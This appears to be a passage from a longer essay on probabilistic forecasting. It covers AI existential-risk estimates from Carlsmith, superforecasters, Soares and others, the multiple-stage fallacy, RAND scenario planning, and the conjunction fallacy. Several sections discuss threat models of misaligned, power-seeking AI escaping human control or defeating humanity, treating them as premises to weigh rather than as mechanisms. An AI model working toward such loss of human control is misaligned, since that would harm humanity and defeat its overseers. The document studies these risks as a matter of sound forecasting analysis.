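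The definitions also differ, in ways that push the estimates in opposite directions. The superforecasters thought APS systems twice as likely by 2070 as AGI, so the six premises cover more scenarios, which should make the estimate based on them higher. However, the AGI question counts any loss of control that ruins humanity's future, whether or not it follows Carlsmith's steps. The gap between 1% and 2.4% is therefore weak evidence that the superforecasters contradicted themselves. I find the gap between 2.4% and the 0.2% from the separate premises more suspicious, though multiplying medians probably explains part of it.

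Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions. But he admitted that he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher, so to be consistent he had to move at least somewhat towards them.

Their record on AI is another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes forecasts that a group of superforecasters made in 2022 about three tests of language models. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI went on to achieve, while subject experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. This is a reason to doubt mainly the superforecasters' answers about how soon AI will become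 powerful, and less so their answers about whether humanity would lose control, which is where they differed most from Carlsmith.

### Eight tickets in a lottery

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, dismissed *AI 2027* as "a house of improbable longshots" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He supposed that the darker ending depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied their probabilities.

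0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004

This is about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus fairly complained that the scenario gave no probability for each of these steps. But he invented his figures for illustration, and independence is a poor assumption here because each AI system in the scenario helps to build the next. If the first arrives on time, the second becomes much more likely. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then about 1 in 2,600, ten million times Marcus's figure.

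Even that would only be the chance of this particular sequence of events happening by roughly these dates. Marcus said that if one step came late, the whole timetable would move back. That is more reasonable than his calculation, because multiplying treats a step that happens in 2029 as if it never happened. He also seriously doubted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so his starting probabilities may have been too low.

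### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had named this kind of mistake nine years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, by listing six stages that Trump would need to get through and giving him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky criticised the forecast, Trump had got through four of them. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

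Yudkowsky thought Silver had not changed his view of Trump enough when he imagined the later stages. A candidate who wins four times has probably been strong all along and is therefore likely to win again, but it is easy to keep imagining him as weak. Yudkowsky thought even people who know they should take this into account adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

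A restaurant that has to pass five inspections shows how much this can matter. There is a 75% chance that its kitchen is well run, in which case it has a 95% chance of passing each inspection. There is a 25% chance that the kitchen is badly run, and then the chance of passing each one is only 35%. Before anyone knows which kind of kitchen it is, the chance of passing any given inspection is 80%:

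0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

Someone who treats the inspections as independent will put the chance of passing all five at 0.8^5, or 33%. The correct answer has to be worked out separately for each kind of kitchen:

P(all five) = 0.75 × 0.95^5 + 0.25 × 0.35^5 ≈ 0.58

The restaurant has a 58% chance of passing all five inspections, because a badly run kitchen would almost never pass them all and a well-run one usually would. Multiplying the chances of passing each inspection gives the same answer, as long as each pass raises the estimate for the next. The chance of passing is 80% for the first inspection, then about 88%, 92%, 94% and 95% for the next four.

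Those last numbers look overconfident, and people tend to give probabilities near the middle of the range, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. This is another part of Yudkowsky's objection. If an inspector's cautious friend refused to go above 85% for any stage, the answer for the restaurant would fall from 58% to 42%. With enough stages, Yudkowsky warned, "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to keep adding stages.

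The rest of the objection is that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. Assuming that it does was only a small problem in Silver's forecast, but Yudkowsky had often seen this mistake elsewhere. Stopping at 0.56 for the port is the same mistake.

Silver's forecast is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it because it had gone wrong. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The contrast between 25% and 74% is better evidence than Trump's success alone, because it concerns how Silver's stages were connected, but it doesn't show how often forecasts made in stages are too low.

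### Connections that lower the answer

Carlsmith's premises, like the inspections, could easily have something in common. For example, if companies are careless enough to release dangerous AI, governments may also be careless about containing it. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, as one would expect if a person's general outlook affects all six answers.

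But connections between premises can also make the conclusion less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make humanity less likely to lose power. Carlsmith considered both effects. He thought the situation would look dire after so much damage, but that the world might still manage to respond.

If each of five premises has an 80% chance of being true and nothing else is known, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 0% if exactly one of them must be false, and 80% if they are always true or false together. A forecaster therefore needs conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave those, so his multiplication was correct. The dispute is about whether he adjusted each probability enough for the earlier premises.

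He had warned readers about all three problems. He rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also tried asking how likely people were to be fine. He didn't think these checks helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it should give a slightly higher total, but before rounding it gives 4.6% and the longer one gives 5.1%. The difference is tiny compared with his range of 0.1% to 40%, but it suggests that he was adjusting the numbers to agree with an answer he already had.

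Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was a lower bound because it left out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also said he would feel much less worried if one of his premises turned out to be false.

Kokotajlo seems to have allowed more for other routes to the outcome. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Either he thought other routes added about 21 percentage points, or he didn't trust the multiplication. He did mention the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his worries.

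### Does survival need everything to go right?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reached a much higher probability still. He used the version with three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he had estimated quickly and hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy.

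Soares distrusted the totals this method gives, but he still found it useful for locating his disagreement with Carlsmith. His total is about 17 times higher than Carlsmith's. The date when AI becomes powerful accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the difficulty of making it safe accounts for 2.7. The largest factor, 4.8, comes from whether dangerous systems in use would go on to cause a catastrophe, which Carlsmith put at 20% and Soares at 95%.

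His deeper complaint was that the argument treats catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs many conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, uses Carlsmith and Soares as its examples. A conjunctive argument, such as Carlsmith's for catastrophe, needs all of its conditions to hold, while a disjunctive one needs only one of several. Soares sees catastrophe as disjunctive and thinks humanity will survive only if many things go right.

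Whether someone lists conditions for catastrophe or conditions for survival can matter more than the individual probabilities. Suppose a person answers "about 80%" whenever asked how likely a condition is, given the ones before it. With five conditions for catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 33%. With five conditions for survival, the chance of survival is about 33%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 67%.

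Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to Soares's way of arguing too. Suppose AI will face 24 new kinds of situation when it becomes too powerful to correct, and must behave well in all of them. If each has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance of survival, each would need a probability of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But if the AI handles the first 20 safely, it has probably learned something that will help with the other four.

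The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many ways for something to happen, slightly overestimate the probability of each, and add them up. People seldom do the addition. They more often say that "the case is disjunctive" and leave the listener to feel that one of so many routes must succeed. This mistake is harder to catch than Silver's because there are no numbers to check.

Real risks usually combine both kinds of argument. The same reference entry gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions 1 and 2 are both true, or if condition 3 is true. If conditions 1 and 2 have a 30% chance of both being true, and condition 3 has an independent 10% chance, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. Carlsmith's six premises would then be one branch of a larger calculation. How much the other branches add depends on what would happen if one of his premises were false.

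### Is it a fallacy to use stages at all?

Yudkowsky said he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to. His most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman listed about thirty things that could go wrong and gave each a probability.

Several people defended Kaufman. One pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" doesn't distinguish the claim that using stages is a mistake from the claim that people often make particular mistakes when they use them. Another thought Kaufman's reply had shown that he hadn't made those mistakes. Kaufman had already revised the model after other people discussed it. He removed steps that he thought were very likely to succeed, and he cut most of the probability he had set aside for "other" problems because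 he had become more confident that the list was complete. This seems a good example of why it helps to list premises, since other people could see exactly what to challenge.

The example still shows why conditioning is hard. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, that would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop the technology for reviving people. To calculate this properly, Kaufman would have had to imagine such explanations for each of the thirty steps, and almost nobody can do that reliably.

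A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time. They mostly forecast politics and world events a short time ahead, usually with only a few stages. In that work, stages can correct a tendency to assume that the first sign of trouble will lead to a dramatic event, such as a border clash leading to war. Their success is some evidence that a list of three or four stages can work, but it is weak evidence about a list of thirty.

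Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky that using few premises, or none, can hide how many conditions a conclusion needs. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many things to happen. I think this is right, and it also applies to people who give a single number for catastrophe without any argument. Their number may contain the same mistakes, and no one else could find them.

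### The argument over Bentham's Bulldog

The dispute came up again in 2026, after a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI, and gave the chance of each if the ones before it had failed:

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
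|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better safety methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People see warning signs and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog called even this risk insane and wanted far more work done to prevent it.

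He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied that he was committing it. He said he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and still didn't think disaster was close to guaranteed. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who gets through three stages will probably get through the rest.

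Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages isn't enough, and that the review had all three of the faults Yudkowsky described. He objected especially to a passage recommending "the outside view on each step", meaning a general estimate that ignores the details. He imagined someone asking, for each of the next hundred years, whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI that year. A guess of 99% sounds sensible for a single year like 2093, but 0.99^100 is about 37%, so guessing 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms expects disaster himself, but to his credit, he chose an example in which the fallacy makes disaster look too likely.

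The second and third stages are probably the weakest part of Bentham's Bulldog's calculation. He gave both ordinary training and better methods a 70% chance of making AI safe, but if ordinary training fails, that is evidence that the problem is hard and that better methods are less likely to work. If he lowered the chance for better methods to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown to 40%, his estimate of the total risk would more than double, from 2.6% to 6.5%. It would still be far below the near-certainty argued for in the book.

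The meaning of the second stage was also unclear. Bentham's Bulldog had written that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers, might be enough. Harms argued that this technique wouldn't work and might not be in use by then. A reader then suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary safety methods in general, and Harms admitted that much of his criticism might not apply. A broader second stage would leave fewer methods for the third, so the 70% estimate for the third would be harder to defend.

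Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an AI that does exactly what they want. One dangerous system might do enormous damage even if most are safe. Humans might also lose influence gradually as they give up more and more to keep pace with AI. Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI, so the 2.6% alone leaves out most of the risk he saw.

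Finally, Harms objected to counting a global ban as a reason for a low estimate, as the first stage does. A ban would happen only if people took the danger seriously, and he thought a single number didn't show this. Removing the first stage raises the result only from 2.6% to 2.9%. But the fourth stage also depends on governments deciding to act. If superintelligent AI gets built and nobody shuts it down, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. A government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown should look at that figure, because the 2.6% is based on the assumption that governments will probably act if the warning signs appear.

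## Working without probabilities

Many planners never calculate a figure like that 7.2%. They prepare for an assumption to fail without estimating how likely that is. Some critics of AI forecasting go further and argue that nobody has the evidence to estimate the probability of human extinction, and that governments should ignore such estimates.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army from the late 1980s. The army had been planning for a single most likely future, extrapolated from current trends. Dewar and three colleagues wrote in 1993 that this was reasonable during the Cold War, but that no single future is very likely in unsettled times. They preferred to start from an existing plan and ask what would make it fail.

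Planners first list the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. Next they pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers, so planners have to decide what could happen but not how likely it is. The third step is to choose signposts, events that would clearly show an assumption getting weaker. The fourth and fifth steps are to find shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

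The host in Dewar's example of a romantic dinner also has an unreliable car. Taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. If the couple hope to eat outdoors, a morning forecast of rain is a signpost.

Doing everything at once would be expensive, so Dewar and his colleagues gave a rule for what can wait. Planners can postpone an action if they would still have time to take it after the first warning that an assumption was failing. Suppose a port needs six years to build a railway, and a drought would close the canal two years after it began. The port should think about starting the railway now, but it can wait until the drought begins to hire extra lorries.

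The method grew out of Army 21, an exercise in planning up to thirty years ahead. The RAND team read the army's 1990 draft doctrine, interviewed its writers, and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. It then asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep and having to guess what the army was now for. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. From these questions, the team inferred which changes the experts thought possible, such as the United Nations acquiring serious military power. It compared these changes with the 23 assumptions and found that four of the assumptions looked vulnerable.

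Participants in a three-day workshop worked out what the world would be like if each of the four assumptions failed. One assumption was that American long-range weapons would stay effective. Signposts for this assumption were easy to find, because countries usually demonstrate a new technology some time before their forces can use it. The main shaping action was to concentrate research on keeping the weapons effective. Another assumption was that the US Army would keep its leading role in maintaining stability abroad. The participants couldn't find any single event that would clearly show that role changing, since one UN peacekeeping mission proves little. But they sketched an army that could cope with the change, with a small combat force for use overseas and a large reserve for work at home.

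There is little evidence of how well the method works. Dewar says that in late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed an endless boom. When the market fell, the company was less surprised than it might have been, but it hadn't yet fully considered a downturn and wasn't really prepared. The 1993 report acknowledges that watching one plan unfold can't prove the method works unless someone runs a rival plan alongside it.

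### Plans that do well enough

Robust decision making, another method used at RAND, tests plans against far more futures than a workshop could discuss. Analysts decide what counts as an acceptable result, then use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and run it again. In an example from RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, analysts looked for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

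With only two futures, the port authority could do this by hand. Suppose it is choosing between three terminals, with these profits in millions:

| Terminal | Canal stays open | Canal closes |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | −60 |
| Built in stages | 80 | 0 |
| Small | 40 | 20 |

If "acceptable" means not losing money, the large terminal is unacceptable when the canal closes, while the other two options are acceptable in every scenario. Building in stages looks like the robust choice because it also earns most of what the large terminal would if the canal stays open.

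The authority can bring in probabilities at the end, once it knows which ones matter. If q is the chance that the canal closes, the large terminal earns 100 − 160q on average and the staged one earns 80 − 80q. These are equal when q is 0.25, so the authority only needs to judge whether the chance of closure is above or below 25%. Its earlier estimate was 20%, which makes the large terminal slightly better, at 68 million against 64 million. A board that doubted this estimate might reasonably give up the extra 4 million to avoid the chance of losing 60 million.

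### Climate pathways

Climate scientists have had the longest public argument about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The IPCC's Representative Concentration Pathways describe four possible paths for greenhouse gases up to 2100 without assigning a probability to any of them. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, political and social behaviour is very hard to predict that far ahead. Second, governments set up the IPCC, so its scenarios may change what governments do and therefore how likely each scenario is.

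In 2000 a team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic published forty emissions scenarios for the IPCC and declined to say which were more likely. The next year the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the experts who wrote the scenarios wouldn't estimate this, people who knew less would do it instead.

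Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements. Future emissions depend on social and political choices that will be made only once, so the two thought experts' probabilities would make guesses look like science.

Schneider was right about what users would do. Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had published probabilities for future warming that treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely, and many later studies took a high-emission pathway as the expected case. But Nakicenovic's side had a good point about choices, since a government deciding whether to tax carbon gains little from a forecast that already includes a guess about its decision. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall can use such a forecast, because it has almost no influence on global emissions and must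 adapt to them. The scenario writers could have served both by giving conditional forecasts, such as the probability of each level of emissions if governments adopt no new policies.

### Choosing the list is already a judgement

Britain's National Grid also left probabilities out of its energy scenarios. Its outlook manager said in 2014 that the company liked to think of each scenario as "equally plausible", and of the whole set as an envelope containing the true future. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that "equally plausible" suggests no scenario is more likely than another. Describing the set as an envelope is a stronger claim, because it implies that the future will almost certainly fall inside the set.

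National Grid recommended a decision rule called least worst regret, partly because it needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between what it would earn and what the best plan for that future would earn. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the port example, the largest regret is 80 million for the large terminal, 60 million for the small one and 20 million for building in stages, so building in stages is the choice under this rule.

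If the canal stays open and a new mine opens inland, the large terminal would earn 200 million, the staged one 110 million and the small one 40 million. Adding this future to the list raises the largest regret for building in stages to 90 million, while for the large terminal it is still 80 million, so the rule now selects the large terminal. The result is the same whether the mine has a 30% chance of opening or one in a million, so deciding whether the mine is plausible enough to list in effect determines which terminal is chosen.

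Wheatcroft and colleagues make the same objection. Planners who leave out a scenario because it seems unlikely have already judged its likelihood, so they might as well ask how to use that judgement better. Assumption-based planning also needs such judgements. When a list of threats gets too long, Dewar and his colleagues advise dropping the least risky ones, with risk defined roughly as importance multiplied by probability. The method can still be useful, because roughly sorting threats into "plausible" and "not worth our time" takes much less knowledge than choosing between 8% and 12%. But the planners have estimated probabilities without writing them down, where other people could question them.

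### Scenario planning for AI

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes scenario planning for AI policy because forecasts have been poor. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus about AI progress, the combined predictions only narrowly beat chance.

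The simplest version combines two uncertainties. If AGI could arrive in five years, in twenty, or not in the foreseeable future, and making it safe could be easy, moderately hard or very hard, there are nine scenarios. Looking at them together can change which futures seem desirable. For instance, most people worried about AI would like AGI to arrive later, but if safety is easy, they might want it sooner.

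The number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. One study of European competition law used a handful of uncertainties that could combine in 486 ways, so it examined each uncertainty separately and did not cover the combinations. Another listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in total, which gives more than 15 million scenarios. It surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to group their answers into four scenarios. As Convergence Analysis notes, those four scenarios are only as good at predicting as the experts were, and scenario planning was supposed to make up for the weaknesses of expert forecasts.

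Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as an addition to forecasting. It concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that somebody then has to judge which group is more likely. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, includes that judgment by attaching forecasting questions to the scenarios. When a question resolves in a way that contradicts a key assumption, the planners re-evaluate. This is close to Dewar's signposts, except that forecasters estimate each signpost's likelihood beforehand.

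### When the evidence can't support a number

Planners who leave out probabilities usually do so because they can manage without them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue instead that the probabilities aren't worth having, at least for public policy. They don't mind if academics or companies make such forecasts. But a government that stops people from releasing an AI model has to justify this to those who lose out, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain the 10%. They think there are three ways to convince a sceptic of such a forecast, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

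One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

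Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one should occur and how much damage it would do. The closest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

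That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, with no quantitative models behind it.

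They accept that forecasters should allow for the chance that a model is wrong, but no model can calculate that chance, so the final number is still a guess. This fairly describes how Lifland and his colleagues adjust their AI timelines, but it doesn't show that the adjustment makes the forecasts worse.

### Could a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain their estimate of extinction risk, because the record doesn't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Being 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and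 around a trillion with squared error.

Much of this difficulty comes from the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them both, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The cautious forecaster's answers would imply ten events, but only about five would happen. Someone who says 1% for events that are really one in a million is even easier to detect. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event in 300 such questions, but almost certainly none will happen.

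A few hundred questions about rare events are enough to detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks. The harder problem is that none of those events would be much like extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise this problem, using the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe because of the forecaster's record on elections.

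They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason they give is that people who think AI is very powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown. Their other argument is weaker. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they expect an unsure forecaster to report the high end of a range. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The best answer under the scoring rule is the average, about 3.4%, which is much nearer the top of the range. But if those are the forecaster's beliefs, 3.4% is also the right figure to use in a decision.

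Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust somebody, though subject experts did better in the comparison of AI test scores described earlier. They are more comfortable with forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, because people can check these forecasts and learn who is good at making them.

### Acting without the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a cautious government should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

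A government that rejects a restriction is acting on a view of the risk, even if it never states that view. Suppose a rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, because half of 0.1% of $100 trillion is $50 billion. A minister who rejects the rule has to believe that the chance is below 0.1% or that the rule wouldn't work as described.

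The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar point about charity in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024). He argues that rough estimates are better than none, and that people who refuse to estimate often count somebody's interests as zero without saying so. He had just given $1,000 to a charity for farmed shrimp, whose suffering most people leave out of their calculations.

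This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving out the number avoids the judgement. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government, unlike a donor acting on a private guess, has to persuade people who disagree with it. In the example of the $50 billion rule, however, opponents would only have to agree that the chance is above 0.1%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

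### Ninety-nine per cent sure that little is at stake

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, also argues that being nearly certain of a reassuring model is not enough to dismiss high stakes. Ord and colleagues had made a point about how flawed arguments affect estimates of a disaster's probability, and Chappell applies it to the value of preventing one. Even if someone is 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake, a 1% chance of an enormous loss can make the expected loss enormous.

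Chappell was partly answering David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Thorstad had argued that if existential risk is high, preventing a catastrophe is hugely valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for an extremely long time. Thorstad thought this was probably false. Chappell replied that the possibility could easily matter even if it is probably false.

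A small calculation shows how much room. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in every century, for ever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. If someone removed all of this century's risk, the average would rise to five, a gain of one century. Now suppose the risk is 20% this century, but that if humanity survives, it will last another 100,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk would then gain 0.2 × 100,000, or 20,000 centuries. Someone who is 99% sure of the first model and gives the second 1% should calculate:

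expected gain = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20,000 ≈ 201 centuries

The answer is about 200 times what the favoured model gives. Chappell's arithmetic is right, and a critic can't dismiss the time of perils hypothesis just by showing that it is unlikely.

But nearly all of the 201 centuries come from the 1% chance assigned to the second model, and nothing in the calculation supports that figure. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the second model adds only one century. If it is one in a million, the model adds about two years. Thorstad (2025) complains in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that longtermists often defend a doubtful claim by giving it a modest-looking probability, without offering new evidence for it.

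Almost any claim could be given 1% in this way. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. At most a hundred mutually exclusive stories can each have a 1% chance, and people can invent far more than that about the distant future. Most of these stories must therefore have much lower probabilities, and giving one as much as 1% requires some argument for it.

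Some of the invented stories also imply that reducing risk could do harm. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that the same effort would backfire, with a loss of 20,000 centuries. The net gain from the two unlikely models is then (0.01 − 0.009) × 20,000, or 20 centuries instead of 200. The answer now depends on a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two guesses. Chappell had allowed for this exception in his original argument. In a comment on Thorstad's essay, he said that he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

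Thorstad's other objection is that repeating the move quickly shrinks the expected gain. If the 20,000 centuries depend on one doubtful claim with a 1% chance of being true, the expected gain is 200 centuries. With two independent claims, each with a 1% chance, it is two centuries, and with three it is about two years. Thorstad thinks that longtermists make the move many times, about future population, future risk and even the correct moral theory. If they start with a larger future, they can repeat the move more times before the expected gain becomes small, but a larger future also needs more justification.

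In the versions that give the largest values, the time of perils hypothesis combines four claims: risk is high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. If each claim has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8%, close to Chappell's figure; at 3% each, it is less than one in a million. Yudkowsky's warnings about multiplying stages apply here, since a civilisation able to cut its risk that far might well be able to keep it low.

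Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and expect everyone else to supply the arguments. This seems fair for the time of perils hypothesis, which several philosophers have defended at length, but it is less convincing for a claim whose only support is that it would matter a lot if true.

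For AI, the calculation may not need to include the far future. In a world of 8 billion people, the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths. Thorstad's doubts about populations millions of years from now don't affect that figure, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the 0.38% do.

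## How detail and decomposition change probability judgements

An estimate like the superforecasters' 0.38% is a judgement, and the wording of a question can change it. Critics of central scenarios suspect that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, suspects that an outcome seems less likely than it is when people divide it into stages. Both could be right, because adding detail to a story is different from multiplying the probabilities of stages. Psychologists have tested the first idea much more thoroughly than the second.

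### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Yet the geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

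The same thing happened when 245 Canadian students estimated the chance of a flood in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America, and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a breakdown that the others had overlooked. In that case the 0.14% was too low, and the added detail led to a better estimate. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. Relations survived 1983, but that hardly helps to decide which estimate was better, because both probabilities were so small.

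Other experiments rule out this explanation by showing people both statements at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank possible symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked the likely and unlikely symptoms together above the unlikely symptom alone. The doctors hadn't misread the question, since 60 of the 62 asked afterwards said they had taken a symptom to be one among several the patient might have.

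People make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, more often when the parts of a scenario seem to fit together. When 115 students were asked whether it was more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, 58% chose the second. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of another group made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of the effect given the cause and don't lower it enough. A port authority does much the same when it reports 0.7 because it has pictured an open canal. Explaining why one event leads to another therefore makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added event can only make it less probable.

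Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who had imagined Ford winning.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

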